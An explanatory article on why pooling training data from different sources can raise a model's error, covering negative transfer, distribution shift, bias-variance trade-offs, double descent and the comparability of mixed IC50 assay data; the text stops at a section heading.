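# When More Training Data Hurts a Model, and How Selecting or Filtering Sources Can Help

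## What it means for more data to hurt a model

A machine-learning model learns to make predictions from examples. Adding more can make its predictions worse when the examples come from different places, although people who build models usually expect more data to help. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care at one American hospital, then added data on patients from the three hospitals least like it. This quadrupled the training data, but the model's score on the first hospital's patients fell from 0.842 to 0.826, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

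A *source* is a body of data that one organisation collected or one procedure produced, such as a hospital's patient records, a laboratory's assay results or a crawl of the web. The *target* is the setting where people will use and judge the model. In the case above, the target is the first hospital. *Pooling* means training one model on several sources as if they were a single dataset, as when a hospital group combines the records of all its sites in one table.

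### The learning curve

Each example pairs an input, such as a patient's age and blood results, with a label, such as whether the patient survived. The *training set* contains the examples an algorithm uses to fit the model. The *test set* contains examples the developer keeps out of training, so that the model cannot do well on them by memorising. *Error* measures how inaccurate the model's predictions are on the test set. For a yes-or-no label, it is usually the share of predictions that are wrong.

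A *learning curve* plots error against the number of training examples. Viering and Loog (2021) define it formally in *The Shape of Learning Curves*. Let Sₙ be a training set of n examples drawn independently from one probability distribution P. An algorithm A turns this set into a model A(Sₙ), and R(A(Sₙ)) is that model's expected error on new examples from P. The learning curve is the average of R(A(Sₙ)) over many training sets of size n, because a single set may give an unusually low or high error. In practice, a developer estimates the curve by training models on random sets of several sizes, testing each model on examples left out of its training set, and averaging the results at each size.

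Error usually falls as training data grows, because chance patterns are more misleading in small samples. If two of the ten patients who received a drug happened to die, a model may treat the drug as a sign of danger. With a thousand such patients, the death rate gets close to its true value and the false signal fades. For a simple average of n readings, the typical error is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many readings.

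Even adding more of the same kind of data can sometimes hurt. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured learning curves for about two dozen standard algorithms, run without tuning, on 72 spreadsheet-style datasets. Error rose significantly at some point on 11.1% of the curves as the training set grew, and on 7.1% it finished significantly above an earlier low. The statistical test could give false positives on up to 5% of curves, so the true rates may be much lower. A few algorithms produced most of the badly behaved curves. The share of curves that either rose or bent the wrong way was 58.1% for one type of support vector machine (a classifier that separates cases with a boundary), but only 1.9% for gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. These curves appeared on almost all the datasets, so the algorithm is the first thing to suspect when more of the same data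 hurts.

### More examples, more sources, and data of unknown origin

The learning curve shows only what happens when a model is trained on more examples from the same P. People also use "more data" to mean adding a new source or adding data of unknown origin, and the curve covers neither.

Adding a new source changes both the number of examples and the mixture they come from. Shen and colleagues separated these two effects in an experiment on American census data, where the task was to predict the income bracket of people in South Dakota. They first trained on up to 4,000 South Dakotans, and accuracy on other South Dakotans rose as expected. Then they added 12,000 Californians. Accuracy fell by 2.5% for logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, converted to a probability) and by 2.6% to 3.5% for three other algorithms. Only XGBoost, another method built from decision trees, avoided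 a significant drop. In a second run, they kept the mixture fixed at three Californians to one South Dakotan and grew the training set from 4,000 to 16,000. Accuracy rose for every algorithm, though it stayed below the first run's best. Both runs ended with the same mixture and the same number of records, and the drop in the first run came from the change in its mixture.

Adding data from other sources does not always hurt a model, even when those sources are a poor substitute for local data. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) used 122,251 intensive-care stays from three American health systems. They trained LightGBM, also a tree method, on each system's records separately and on all three systems' records together. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale, models trained at one system and tested at another scored 0.079 lower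 on average than models trained where they were tested. But pooling the records changed the three systems' scores from 0.787 to 0.784, from 0.793 to 0.804 and from 0.800 to 0.797, all within the margins of error.

How much data a hospital already has also matters. Burkhart and colleagues used a different kind of model, a neural network that learns to predict the next event in a patient's record, and found that training across sites helped most where local records were scarce. Training on local records alone performed as well after roughly 3,000 examples, though the exact number varied by hospital and measure.

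Data of unknown origin are a different problem. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) examines two health datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, from Kaggle, a website where people share data and compete to build models. Neither dataset came with a record of when, where, why or how it was collected. The paper identifies 125 published studies that built prediction models on these datasets, and reports evidence that three of the models reached clinical practice. Journals have retracted seven articles that used the datasets, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university whose researchers led the work.

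A developer could still measure whether adding such records raises error on patients of known origin. But a study that both trains and tests on them can report excellent accuracy that doesn't apply to any identifiable group of people. Sometimes the labels are wrong. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) describes a collection of face photographs that researchers had used to train stroke detectors. The collection included people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis not caused by stroke, and celebrities on the red carpet.

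### How sources differ

Most differences between known sources begin with the *collection protocol*, the rules and conditions for sampling, measuring and labelling the data. For example, *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compares three collections of mammograms. One came from a Canadian screening programme that invites healthy women, and only 149 of its 5,997 exams looked suspicious. The other two held cases that a biopsy had confirmed as benign or malignant, with no normal screening exams, and one of these consisted of scans of old film. The three collections differ in whom they include, in the equipment used and in what the labels mean.

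*Distribution shift* is any difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is applied to in the target. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, models that predicted deaths in intensive care scored between 6.45 and 11.5 points lower, out of 100, when they were moved from the hospital where they were trained to another. Two kinds of shift need separate names because they require different remedies.

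Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(x), differs between source and target, but the probability of label y given input x, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, a hospital faces covariate shift when it borrows records from a clinic with older patients, provided that patients of the same age with the same test results have the same risk in both places. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons.

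Under *model shift*, P(y | x) differs between sources, so the same input has a different expected label in each. Two laboratories may test one compound against one protein at different temperatures and measure systematically different binding strengths. One hospital may record only deaths on the ward while another also counts deaths within 30 days of discharge. Many papers, including the benchmark *GeSS* (2023), call this "concept shift". A single flexible model can in principle be right on every source under covariate shift, but under model shift it also needs some way to tell which source a case came from. A source with model shift can still be useful. *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves for linear models that whether such a source helps or hurts depends on the size of the shift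 and on how many examples each side has.

*Label noise* is error or inconsistency in the recorded answers, such as when a clerk enters the wrong diagnosis code or two radiologists read the same X-ray differently. A larger sample helps average out random mistakes, but if one hospital always makes the same mistake, adding more of its records won't cancel it, and the mistake acts as model shift.

*Negative transfer* occurs when adding a source makes predictions on the target worse than training without it. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, treat it as a long-standing obstacle to reusing data across settings. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (2018) defines it relative to a particular algorithm A. Under this definition, negative transfer occurs when R(A(S, T)) > R(A(∅, T)), where A(S, T) is the model that A builds from source data S and target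 data T, A(∅, T) is the model it builds from the target data alone, and R is error on the target. The algorithm has to be the same on both sides. Otherwise, a bad algorithm that ignored the source would count as a case of negative transfer just because a better algorithm had lower error.

The mammography study fits this definition. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues trained a classifier on the Canadian screening exams, and it scored 0.737 on held-out screening exams. Adding abnormal cases from one outside collection lowered the score to 0.644, adding them from the other lowered it to 0.640, and adding them from both lowered it to 0.620. This was a harsh test, though, because the team added only abnormal cases, so every outside image had the same label. The experiment doesn't show how a balanced set of outside exams would have affected the score.

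### Two ways to keep score

The scores of this kind quoted so far are AUROCs, or areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a model that predicts illness, AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one sick and one healthy patient in which the sick patient gets the higher risk score. Suppose a model gives two sick patients scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three healthy patients 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The patient at 0.8 outranks all three healthy patients and the patient at 0.4 outranks two, so the model orders five of the six pairs correctly and its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A model that guesses gets half the pairs right on average, for an AUROC of 0.5. Some papers multiply AUROC by 100.

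AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it needs no decision about how high a score should trigger an alarm. It is also a single number for everyone in the test set, and so is average accuracy. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, therefore split their test patients into four groups, by hospital and by whether the patient had the disease, and reported the accuracy of whichever group did worst. This is *worst-group accuracy*. Some invented counts show why it can disagree with the average:

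| Group in the test set | Patients | Correct, trained on hospital A | Correct, trained on A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital A, disease | 20 | 14 (70%) | 17 (85%) |
| Hospital A, no disease | 80 | 64 (80%) | 68 (85%) |
| Hospital B, disease | 10 | 7 (70%) | 3 (30%) |
| Hospital B, no disease | 90 | 72 (80%) | 81 (90%) |
| Everyone | 200 | 157 (78.5%) | 169 (84.5%) |

Average accuracy rises by six points, but worst-group accuracy drops from 70% to 30% because the pooled model now misses seven of the ten sick patients at hospital B. Those ten patients make up a twentieth of the test set, so the errors on them have little effect on the average.

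Worst-group accuracy also varies a lot when groups are small. At the hospital in the opening example, adding the three most similar hospitals raised AUROC to 0.855, but worst-group accuracy fell from 0.750 to 0.500. Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to small samples. In a group of four patients, one more mistake would lower accuracy by that much.

A claim that more data hurts a model therefore has to specify the target and the measure. Changing the target alone can change the conclusion. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* provides an example from three Dutch hospitals. Pooling data from two of them left AUROC unchanged at both, at 70.9 and 74.0 out of 100. At the third, which had contributed no training data, the pooled model scored 71.1, while the models trained on a single hospital's data scored 69.7 and 70.5. This slight gain was smaller than the spread between repeated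 runs, and the pooled model still scored well below the third hospital's own model, which reached 76.5. Pooling therefore made no difference at the first two hospitals but may have helped a little at the third.

Once the target and the measure are settled, a developer considering a new source can first compare the collection protocols and check whether a model could exploit the differences between them. The next step is to test the source on a small scale before committing to it. If the differences have a known cause, the developer can try to correct for them before discarding the source, since discarding it also loses its examples. The developer can then select which sources to keep and decide how much each should count. Filtering, which means removing sources or single examples by a rule or a score before training, comes last. It needs a separate check on the same target and the same groups,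 because a filter can remove the cases the model needed.

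## Why an added source can raise error

Adding a source gives a model more examples, which reduces the part of its error that comes from chance. But it can also pull the model's predictions towards values that are wrong for the target. For the simplest prediction, an average, a few lines of algebra show which effect is larger.

### Estimating an average

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate the average level of a blood marker among its patients. It has readings from n_T of them, and a second hospital offers readings from n_S of its own patients. At each hospital, readings vary around that hospital's average with variance s² (the mean squared distance from that average). The second hospital's average is higher by an offset d, perhaps because its machine overstates the level.

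With target data alone, the estimated average has an expected squared error of s²/n_T. This error is all *variance*, meaning the amount by which an estimate changes from one random sample to the next. Pooling lowers the variance to s²/(n_T + n_S), but it adds *bias*, an error that stays the same however often the hospital repeats the exercise. A share n_S/(n_T + n_S) of the pooled readings is too high by d, so the bias is d times that share. Expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias:

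error = s²/(n_T + n_S) + (d·n_S/(n_T + n_S))²

Pooling helps when this is below s²/n_T, which simplifies to:

d² < s²(1/n_T + 1/n_S)

The table works this out for n_T = 50, s² = 1 and d = 0.3.

| Source readings added | Variance | Squared bias | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0200 | 0 | 0.0200 |
| 6 | 0.0179 | 0.0010 | 0.0189 |
| 14 | 0.0156 | 0.0043 | 0.0199 |
| 50 | 0.0100 | 0.0225 | 0.0325 |
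| 500 | 0.0018 | 0.0744 | 0.0762 |

Adding about six source readings gives the lowest error. Adding more than 14 makes the error higher than using none, and adding 500 nearly quadruples it. With an unlimited supply of source readings, the error would approach the squared offset, d², or 0.09, because averaging removes the scatter but not the offset. If the offset were below s/√n_T, about 0.14 here, adding any number of source readings would reduce the error.

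The hospital doesn't have to count every reading equally. Pooling 500 source readings with 50 target readings gives the source's average a weight of 500/550, or 0.91. Suppose the hospital instead gives the source's average a weight w and its own average 1 − w. The expected squared error is then (1 − w)²·s²/n_T + w²·(s²/n_S + d²), which is lowest at:

w = (s²/n_T) / (s²/n_T + s²/n_S + d²)

With 500 source readings, the best weight is 0.18 and the error falls to 0.0164, which is lower than the error from the target data alone and the best pooled result in the table. The gain is still small, since adding about 11 readings from the hospital's own patients, for a total of 61, would do as well.

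This calculation assumes that the hospital knows d, but in practice it has to estimate d from the same data. The obvious estimate is the difference between the two sample averages, which has a standard error of √(s²(1/n_T + 1/n_S)), or 0.15 with 500 source readings. A true offset of 0.3 could easily be estimated as 0.1 or 0.5. Pooling helps only when d² is less than the square of this standard error, so it starts to hurt once the offset exceeds one standard error. A significance test at the 5% level would detect an offset of that size only about one time in six, so finding "no significant difference" between two sources is weak grounds for pooling them.

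Underestimating d is worse than overestimating it. If the hospital assumed d was 0.1, it would give the source a weight of 0.63, and the error would be 0.039, almost twice the error from the target data alone. If it assumed 0.6, the error would be 0.018, which is still lower than with the target data alone.

An offset can also come from which people the records include. Shen and colleagues describe a 2018 formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng. If a dataset covers a fraction f of a population, and ρ is the correlation between being in the dataset and the quantity of interest, the dataset estimates the population average no better than a random sample of about f/((1 − f)ρ²) people. For 10,000 records from a city of a million, a correlation of 0.005 reduces the effective sample to about 400.

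### From averages to regression

Linear regression predicts a label as a weighted sum of inputs, and the weights are its coefficients. If the source and the target have different true coefficients, β_S and β_T, the difference is a model shift and does the work that d did above. Obst, Ghattas and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer Learning for Linear Regression*, derive the exact change in error when each dataset has more examples than inputs. In the simplest case, a developer fits the coefficients on the source and applies them unchanged to a target case with inputs x. Compared with fitting on the target data, squared error falls by:

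gain(x) = σ_T²·xᵀΣ_T⁻¹x − σ_S²·xᵀΣ_S⁻¹x − (xᵀ(β_T − β_S))²

Here σ² is the noise variance in each dataset, and Σ is a matrix measuring how much data lies in each direction of the input space. The first term is the variance the developer avoids by not relying on the target data, the second is the variance of the source fit, and the last is the squared bias from model shift. Negative transfer occurs when the gain is negative.

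Because every term depends on x, the same source can help in some cases and harm in others. Obst and colleagues tested this on electricity demand in two American zones, with source data from April to September and target data from September to December. They adjusted the source model with a limited number of training steps on the target data, then used a statistical test to choose between it and a model trained only on the target data for each day of the following year. The test favoured the adjusted model in the months the source had covered and the target-only model in the cold months. Choosing a model each day gave a lower error than using either one throughout.

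A test was needed because the true coefficients and noise variances are unknown, and putting estimates of them straight into the gain formula worked poorly. A weakness of the test is that the user must supply an upper limit on the size of the model shift.

A source that is only noisier is much less dangerous than one with an offset. In the hospital average example, if d is zero and the source's readings have v times the variance of the target's, plain pooling hurts only when v is above 2 + n_S/n_T. With 50 readings on each side, the source's variance would have to be more than three times the target's, and with 500 source readings, more than twelve times. More source data therefore makes noise easier to tolerate, whereas it made the offset worse.

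Missing inputs can act as this kind of noise. In *Transfer Learning Across Datasets with Different Input Dimensions*, Silvestrin, van Zanten and colleagues (2022) studied old records that lack a measurement included in new ones, such as the output of a recently installed sensor. If the missing input has an average of zero and is independent of the recorded inputs, leaving it out adds to the noise variance but causes no bias. They suggest weighting each dataset by one over its noise variance, which the developer can estimate from the errors of a separate fit to each. If the missing input is related to the recorded ones, however, leaving it out can cause bias. For example, if old records lack smoking status and the older patients smoked more, the coefficient on age will include part of the effect of smoking, which creates a model shift between the old and new data.

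### Models that fit their training data exactly

Added data can raise error even when the source and target do not differ, if the model has more coefficients than training examples. Such a model can *interpolate*, or match every training label exactly, including its noise. Many sets of coefficients do this, and standard training that starts from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, called the minimum-norm solution.

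Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, worked out what happens as examples from a single distribution accumulate. With p independent inputs of equal variance and n < p examples, the error above the unavoidable noise is approximately:

(1 − n/p)·‖β‖² + σ²·n/(p − n)

The first term comes from directions in the input space that no example covers, where the model makes no use of the signal, and it shrinks as n grows. The second term comes from fitting noise, and it grows without limit as n approaches p. With few examples, many sets of small coefficients match the labels, but when n equals p, only one set of any size does. Near that point, each new example lies almost entirely within the directions that earlier examples cover, so the model can match the noise in the new label only by putting a very large coefficient on the small part that is new.

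In Nakkiran's example, p is 1,000, the signal ‖β‖² is 1 and the noise variance is 0.01. The formula gives an error of 0.51 at 500 examples and 0.19 at 900, its lowest point before the peak. At 990 examples the error rises to 1.00. Past 1,000 examples the model can no longer match every label, and the error falls to 0.10 at 1,100. Researchers call this fall, rise and second fall *sample-wise double descent*. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) derives confidence intervals for the error at different sample sizes and compares them to confirm the rise under certain assumptions.

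A pooled model can climb the same peak. Song, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning*, analysed a minimum-norm model that fits source and target data together, again with independent inputs of equal variance. With n = n_T + n_S examples in total, and fewer examples than inputs, its error is approximately:

σ²·n/(p − n) + ((p − n)/p)·‖β_T‖² + (n_S(p − n_S)/(p(p − n)))·‖β_S − β_T‖²

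Only the last term involves model shift. One of the paper's set-ups has 600 inputs, 100 target examples and 300 source examples. Suppose the signal ‖β_T‖² is 2, the noise variance is 1, and the source is identical to the target, so the last term is zero. Training on the target alone gives an error of 1.87, of which 1.67 is missed signal and 0.20 is fitted noise. Pooling the two reduces the missed signal to 0.67 but raises the fitted noise to 2.00, for a total error of 2.67. A source of 1,100 examples would have helped, because the combined 1,200 examples would be well past the peak and the error would be about 1.00.

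Comparing the pooled error with the target-only error gives exact thresholds for negative transfer. Pooling hurts whatever the source is like if the signal-to-noise ratio, ‖β_T‖²/σ², is at or below p²/((p − n)(p − n_T)). In this set-up that is 3.6. Above it, pooling helps only if the shift-to-signal ratio, ‖β_S − β_T‖²/‖β_T‖², is less than:

(p − n)/(p − n_S) − p²/((p − n_S)(p − n_T)) · σ²/‖β_T‖²

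At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 the limit is 0.43, and it never exceeds 0.67 at any ratio. In simulations with 300 source examples, Song and colleagues found results that closely matched the predicted boundary. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from the noisiest cases, because at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, predicting zero for everyone can beat both models.

The number of source examples can have an optimum even with a more careful method than pooling. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, first fit the source exactly, then look for coefficients that fit the target exactly while staying as close as possible to the source's. Write SNR for the signal-to-noise ratio, measured with the source's noise, and SSR for the shift-to-signal ratio. If the signal is strong enough and SSR is below 1, the best number of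 source examples is:

n_S = p − 1 − √(p(p − 1)/(SNR·(1 − SSR)))

With 600 inputs, an SNR of 10 and an SSR of 0.4, the best number of source examples is 354. Beyond that the benefit shrinks, and it is gone at 499. Even with no shift, the best number is only 409, so this optimum has a different cause from the optimum of six readings in the hospital example, where the offset increased the error of larger samples. In this case, the source model fits more of its own noise as the number of source examples approaches the number of inputs.

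Pooling did far worse than the two-step method in several of Kim and colleagues' simulations. One simulation used 25 target examples and three shifted sources of 75 examples each. Even at an SSR of 0.6, the two-step method beat the target-only model, while the pooled model had much higher error than both. Pooling could still do better when the sources had no shift.

Differences in the inputs alone, called covariate shift, have a less predictable effect. Song and colleagues found that covariate shift lowered the pooled model's error when the source was small relative to the number of inputs, and raised it otherwise. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, a source adds less variance when its inputs vary in the same directions as the target's but more widely. This makes sense because a slope is easier to estimate from points that are far apart.

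*Regularisation*, which penalises large coefficients, can remove the peak. Ridge regression, for example, is a linear model with a penalty on the sum of squared coefficients. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that in Nakkiran's setting, extra examples never raise ridge regression's expected error if the penalty has its best value. The paper also gives a counterexample with unusual inputs and uneven noise, so the guarantee isn't universal. A developer who sees error rise after adding a source should retune the penalty before concluding that the source caused the rise.

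Lowering the added source's weight has no effect on a minimum-norm model. The model matches every label exactly, and multiplying an equation by a constant doesn't change its solution. Song and colleagues show that any positive weights give the same coefficients. Source weights matter only when the model doesn't fit the labels exactly, for instance because of a penalty.

### What error bounds can and cannot show

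The formulas above cover averages and linear models. For classifiers in general, theorists have upper bounds, which give a ceiling on the error and not its value. The best known comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let H be the set of classifiers that an algorithm can choose from, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the error rates of a classifier h on the source and the target. Leaving out a term for the limited size of the samples, every h in H satisfies:

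ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ

The middle term measures how much the distributions of source inputs D_S and target inputs D_T differ, counting only differences that classifiers in H can detect. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence d_HΔH is twice the largest gap between those two fractions over all pairs of classifiers, and computing it requires no labels. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H can reach.

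To prove the bound, let g be the classifier with the lowest combined error. On the target, h can be wrong only where g is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target is at most ½·d_HΔH higher than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

The bound captures covariate shift in the divergence term and model shift in λ. Suppose two laboratories test the same samples, but one reverses every label. The divergence is zero because the inputs match, but λ is 1, which makes the bound useless. Comparing unlabelled inputs would not reveal the problem. Estimating λ requires target labels, and as Ben-David and colleagues point out, someone with enough of those wouldn't need the source.

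They also bound the error of a classifier trained on both datasets, with weight w on the source's error rate and 1 − w on the target's. If the source supplies a share q of the m training examples, the part of the bound that depends on w is:

2B·√(w²/q + (1 − w)²/(1 − q)) + 2wA

A is the total difference between source and target, the sum of half the divergence, λ and a sampling term. B is roughly √(C/m), where C is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of classifiers is. The square root in the bound is smallest when every example has equal weight, and the second part is smallest when the source has no weight, so choosing the weights again means trading variance against bias.

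In this bound, the best source weight is exactly zero once there are at least C/A² target examples, even if the source is infinitely large. For a linear classifier with 1,600 inputs and A = 0.715, the cut-off is about 3,130 target examples. In the hospital example, the best weight was always above zero. The results differ because a small weight w adds only negligible bias, in proportion to w², while the bound's penalty for that bias is proportional to w. The cut-off is therefore a property of the bound, and it doesn't prove that a source is worthless to a developer with 4,000 target examples.

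Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews, using clothing reviews as the target and reviews of other products as sources. The measured error and the bound changed in similar ways as the weight varied, and more distant sources led to higher error. But the bound's values meant little as estimates of the error, since for books and DVDs the distance term alone was well above ½, the error rate of a coin toss.

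Shen and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to a developer who adds sources one after another. They measure the difference δ between the training data and the test data with an *f-divergence*, a family of measures that includes the widely used Kullback–Leibler divergence. The δ of a mixture is never more than the average δ of its parts, weighted by size. Let c be the gap between that average and the mixture's actual δ. After adding a source S_k with n_k examples, for a total of n, their lemma says that if

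δ(S_k, test) − c·n/n_k ≥ δ(training data with S_k, test)

then

δ(training data with S_k, test) ≥ δ(training data without S_k, test).

Adding a source moves the training data further from the test data, or leaves the distance unchanged, if the source is far enough beyond the resulting mixture in its distance from the test data. The margin is needed because differences between sources and the test data can cancel out. For example, one hospital's patients might be 20% women and another's 80%, while the test data is 50% women. Both hospitals' proportions are far from the test data's, but a mixture with equal numbers of patients from each matches it exactly.

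The lemma directly concerns only distance. Shen and colleagues connect distance to error through a bound like Ben-David's, in which a larger divergence raises the upper limit on error. The error itself doesn't have to rise, because it may have been far below the old limit, and it may even fall as the limit rises. In their census experiment, the estimated divergence from the South Dakotan test set grew as they added Californian records, but XGBoost's accuracy didn't drop significantly.

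### When a larger model can fit both sources

A simple model may do badly on pooled data because it can't represent a relation that both datasets share. Suppose the label is exactly x² everywhere, target inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and source inputs are spread evenly between 2 and 3. This is pure covariate shift. The best straight line for the target alone has a mean squared error of about 0.006. Adding an equal amount of source data makes the best line much steeper and raises its error on the target to 0.34. A model with a squared term fits both datasets perfectly, so the added data doesn't raise its error.

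Extra capacity can't fix the error, however, when the source and target label the same inputs differently. Shen and colleagues ran a small experiment in which the label was sin(x) in the target and −sin(x) in the source. They trained on 10 target examples and then added up to 90 from the source. The fitted curve moved towards −sin(x), and the error on the target grew. If a tenth of the examples at each x come from the target, the prediction with the lowest squared error on the pooled data is 0.1·sin(x) − 0.9·sin(x), or −0.8·sin(x), whatever the model's size, and its error on the target is higher than that of predicting zero everywhere.

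The best a pooled model can generally do at input x is to average the sources' relations, weighting each source by its share of the training examples at x. If the sources occupy separate regions of the input space, one source has all the weight at any given x, and a flexible model can learn each relation separately. Where the sources overlap and disagree, the model's prediction falls between their relations, and the source with more examples there has more influence.

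Capacity doesn't fully explain the census results either. Gradient boosting and a neural network are also flexible, yet both lost accuracy where XGBoost held steady. A larger model also has more coefficients to estimate, which can bring it closer to the double-descent peak. However, Nakkiran and colleagues prove that for one family of linear models, a larger model is never worse on average if its penalty is optimally tuned.

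A developer can resolve a contradiction by adding an input that identifies which relation applies, such as the hospital's name. In the blood-marker example, a model with a separate average for each hospital would avoid the offset, but it would learn nothing about the first hospital from the second, and its error would return to 0.020. The second hospital's data helps only to the extent that the model treats the two hospitals as having something in common. If disease is more common at one hospital than another, the model can also use the name as a shortcut for predicting disease. Recording the cause of the difference, such as the assay temperature or the definition of a death, is often better because a model can then apply what it learns to a new laboratory or hospital that works the same way.

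## Checking whether sources measured the same thing

Many differences between sources show up in the values and their documentation, so a developer can look for them before training a model, then record their causes or correct for them. Drug-potency data are a good test case because public databases often hold different laboratories' measurements of the same molecule.

### What a potency value records

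An *assay* is a laboratory procedure that measures what a substance does, such as how strongly a compound blocks a protein. Each assay has its own collection protocol and can count as a source. The usual result is an *IC50*, the concentration of a compound that halves a biological response, such as the speed of an enzyme's reaction. A lower IC50 means a more potent compound. *Ki* measures how tightly the compound binds to the protein. It is the concentration at which the compound occupies half the protein molecules when nothing competes for the binding site.

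Potencies vary by factors of many thousands, so chemists usually work with pIC50 = −log₁₀(IC50), with the IC50 in moles per litre. An IC50 of 1 micromolar becomes 6, and one of 100 nanomolar becomes 7. A difference of one *log unit* is a tenfold difference in IC50, and 0.3 log units is about twofold.

An enzyme's *substrate* is the molecule it acts on. Many inhibitors compete with the substrate for the same site, so with more substrate present, it takes more inhibitor to halve the reaction. Kalliokoski, Kramer and colleagues (2013), in *Comparability of Mixed IC50 Data*, use the Cheng–Prusoff equation for the simplest case, which rearranges to:

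IC50 = Ki·(1 + [S]/Km)

[S] is the substrate concentration, and Km is the concentration at which the enzyme works at half its top speed. Suppose a compound has a Ki of 100 nanomolar. A laboratory that sets [S] equal to Km will record an IC50 of 200 nanomolar (a pIC50 of 6.7), while one that sets [S] to nine times Km will record 1,000 nanomolar (6.0), even though both measured correctly.

In this example, every competitive inhibitor shifts by the same 0.7 log units, like the offset between the two hospitals' blood-marker readings. Other conditions affect some molecules more than others, so subtracting a constant won't correct for them. A compound that binds slowly looks weaker after five minutes of incubation than after an hour, while one that binds quickly looks the same at both times. In living cells, a compound may have to cross the cell membrane to reach its target, and cell types differ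 in how quickly they break compounds down or pump them out. A mutation in the protein can weaken the binding of one compound and leave another's unchanged.

*Embracing assay heterogeneity with neural processes for markedly improved bioactivity predictions* (2023) gives examples of both kinds. In one pair of related assays, the readings correlated strongly but differed by a systematic offset. In another pair, the correlation was only 0.26, so a compound's potency in one assay was a poor predictor of its potency in the other.

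### The overlap test

Researchers pool assays because most cover only a few compounds. Landrum and Riniker (2024), in *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources*, studied ChEMBL, a free database of measurements drawn largely from chemistry papers and patents. It held more than 85,000 IC50 assays, but over 60,000 of them covered fewer than ten compounds and only 54 covered more than 500. The best way to check whether two assays are compatible is to read the papers that reported them, but this is impractical for a protein such as hERG, a potassium channel in the heart, which had 2,020 assays.

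Their alternative is an *overlap test*, in which they compared the values for compounds that two assays on the same protein had both measured. A difference below 0.3 log units is within the usual experimental error, so it supports treating the assays as compatible. They also counted differences above one log unit, an arbitrary threshold for a clearly meaningful disagreement.

They ran the test under two sets of rules. The loose rules removed only pairs of values that were identical or differed by exactly 3.0, since these are probably copies or unit errors. The strict rules, which they call "maximal curation", also required the two assays to match on nine *metadata* fields, meaning recorded facts about how the measurement was made. These included the assay type, organism, tissue and cell type. The strict rules also excluded:

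- pairs of assays from the same paper, because researchers who run two assays on one protein have usually changed something between them;
- assays whose descriptions mention a mutant or variant, because ChEMBL gives all variants of a protein the same identifier;
- assays with more than 100 compounds, to avoid review articles that repeat other people's results;
- assays without the database's top confidence score for having identified the right protein.

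The table gives the results, including an extra Ki row explained below. Kendall's τ measures how similarly two assays rank the same compounds. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Value and rules | Compounds compared | Differ by more than 0.3 | Differ by more than 1 | Kendall's τ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IC50, loose | 38,022 | 64% | 27% | 0.51 |
| IC50, strict | 340 | 48% | 13% | 0.71 |
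| Ki, loose | 7,734 | 67% | 30% | 0.43 |
| Ki, strict | 2,434 | 69% | 32% | 0.27 |
| Ki, strict, 239 assays removed | 115 | 58% | 25% | 0.67 |

Under the loose rules, 64% of the IC50 pairs differed by more than 0.3 log units, which is more than experimental error would explain. If the differences were ordinary scatter that followed a bell curve, only about 12% of pairs would differ by more than one log unit, but 27% did. Some pairs must disagree for other reasons, such as database errors or very different conditions.

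Strict matching halved the share of large disagreements. It also improved agreement when Landrum and Riniker reduced each value to "active" or "inactive", as many models do. They measured this agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. κ rose from 0.50–0.56 to 0.83–0.91, depending on the cut-off.

Strict matching removed almost 99% of the data available for comparison. The 340 remaining compounds came from only 26 assays, so the improved percentages are imprecise. Training sets shrink less, because a compound needs only one measurement to be included. ChEMBL still provided 34 IC50 datasets with at least 500 compounds each after strict matching. A 2026 test directly examined whether the matched data produce better models.

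Kalliokoski and colleagues had earlier reached a milder conclusion from similar numbers. They compared only measurements from laboratories with no authors in common, and about 30% of the IC50 pairs differed by more than one log unit. They estimated the standard deviation of a single IC50 value at 0.68 log units, about 25% higher than for Ki, and concluded that mixing assays adds only a moderate amount of noise. Whether that noise is acceptable depends on the potency differences a model needs to predict. An error of 0.68 log units is nearly fivefold, which is tolerable for separating compounds a thousandfold apart in potency but too large for a chemist choosing between two similar compounds.

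### When matching metadata made agreement worse

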